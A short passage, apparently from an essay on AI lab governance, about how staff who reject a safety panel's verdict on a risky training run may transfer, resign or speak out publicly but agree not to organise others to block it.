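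Some staff would reject even a good panel's verdict. An engineer who believes a training run has a one in ten chance of killing everyone won't feel reassured because three examiners disagree with her. Instead of going back to work on it, she can ask for a transfer or resign, and explain why in public. But the promise would require her to stop organising others to block the run.
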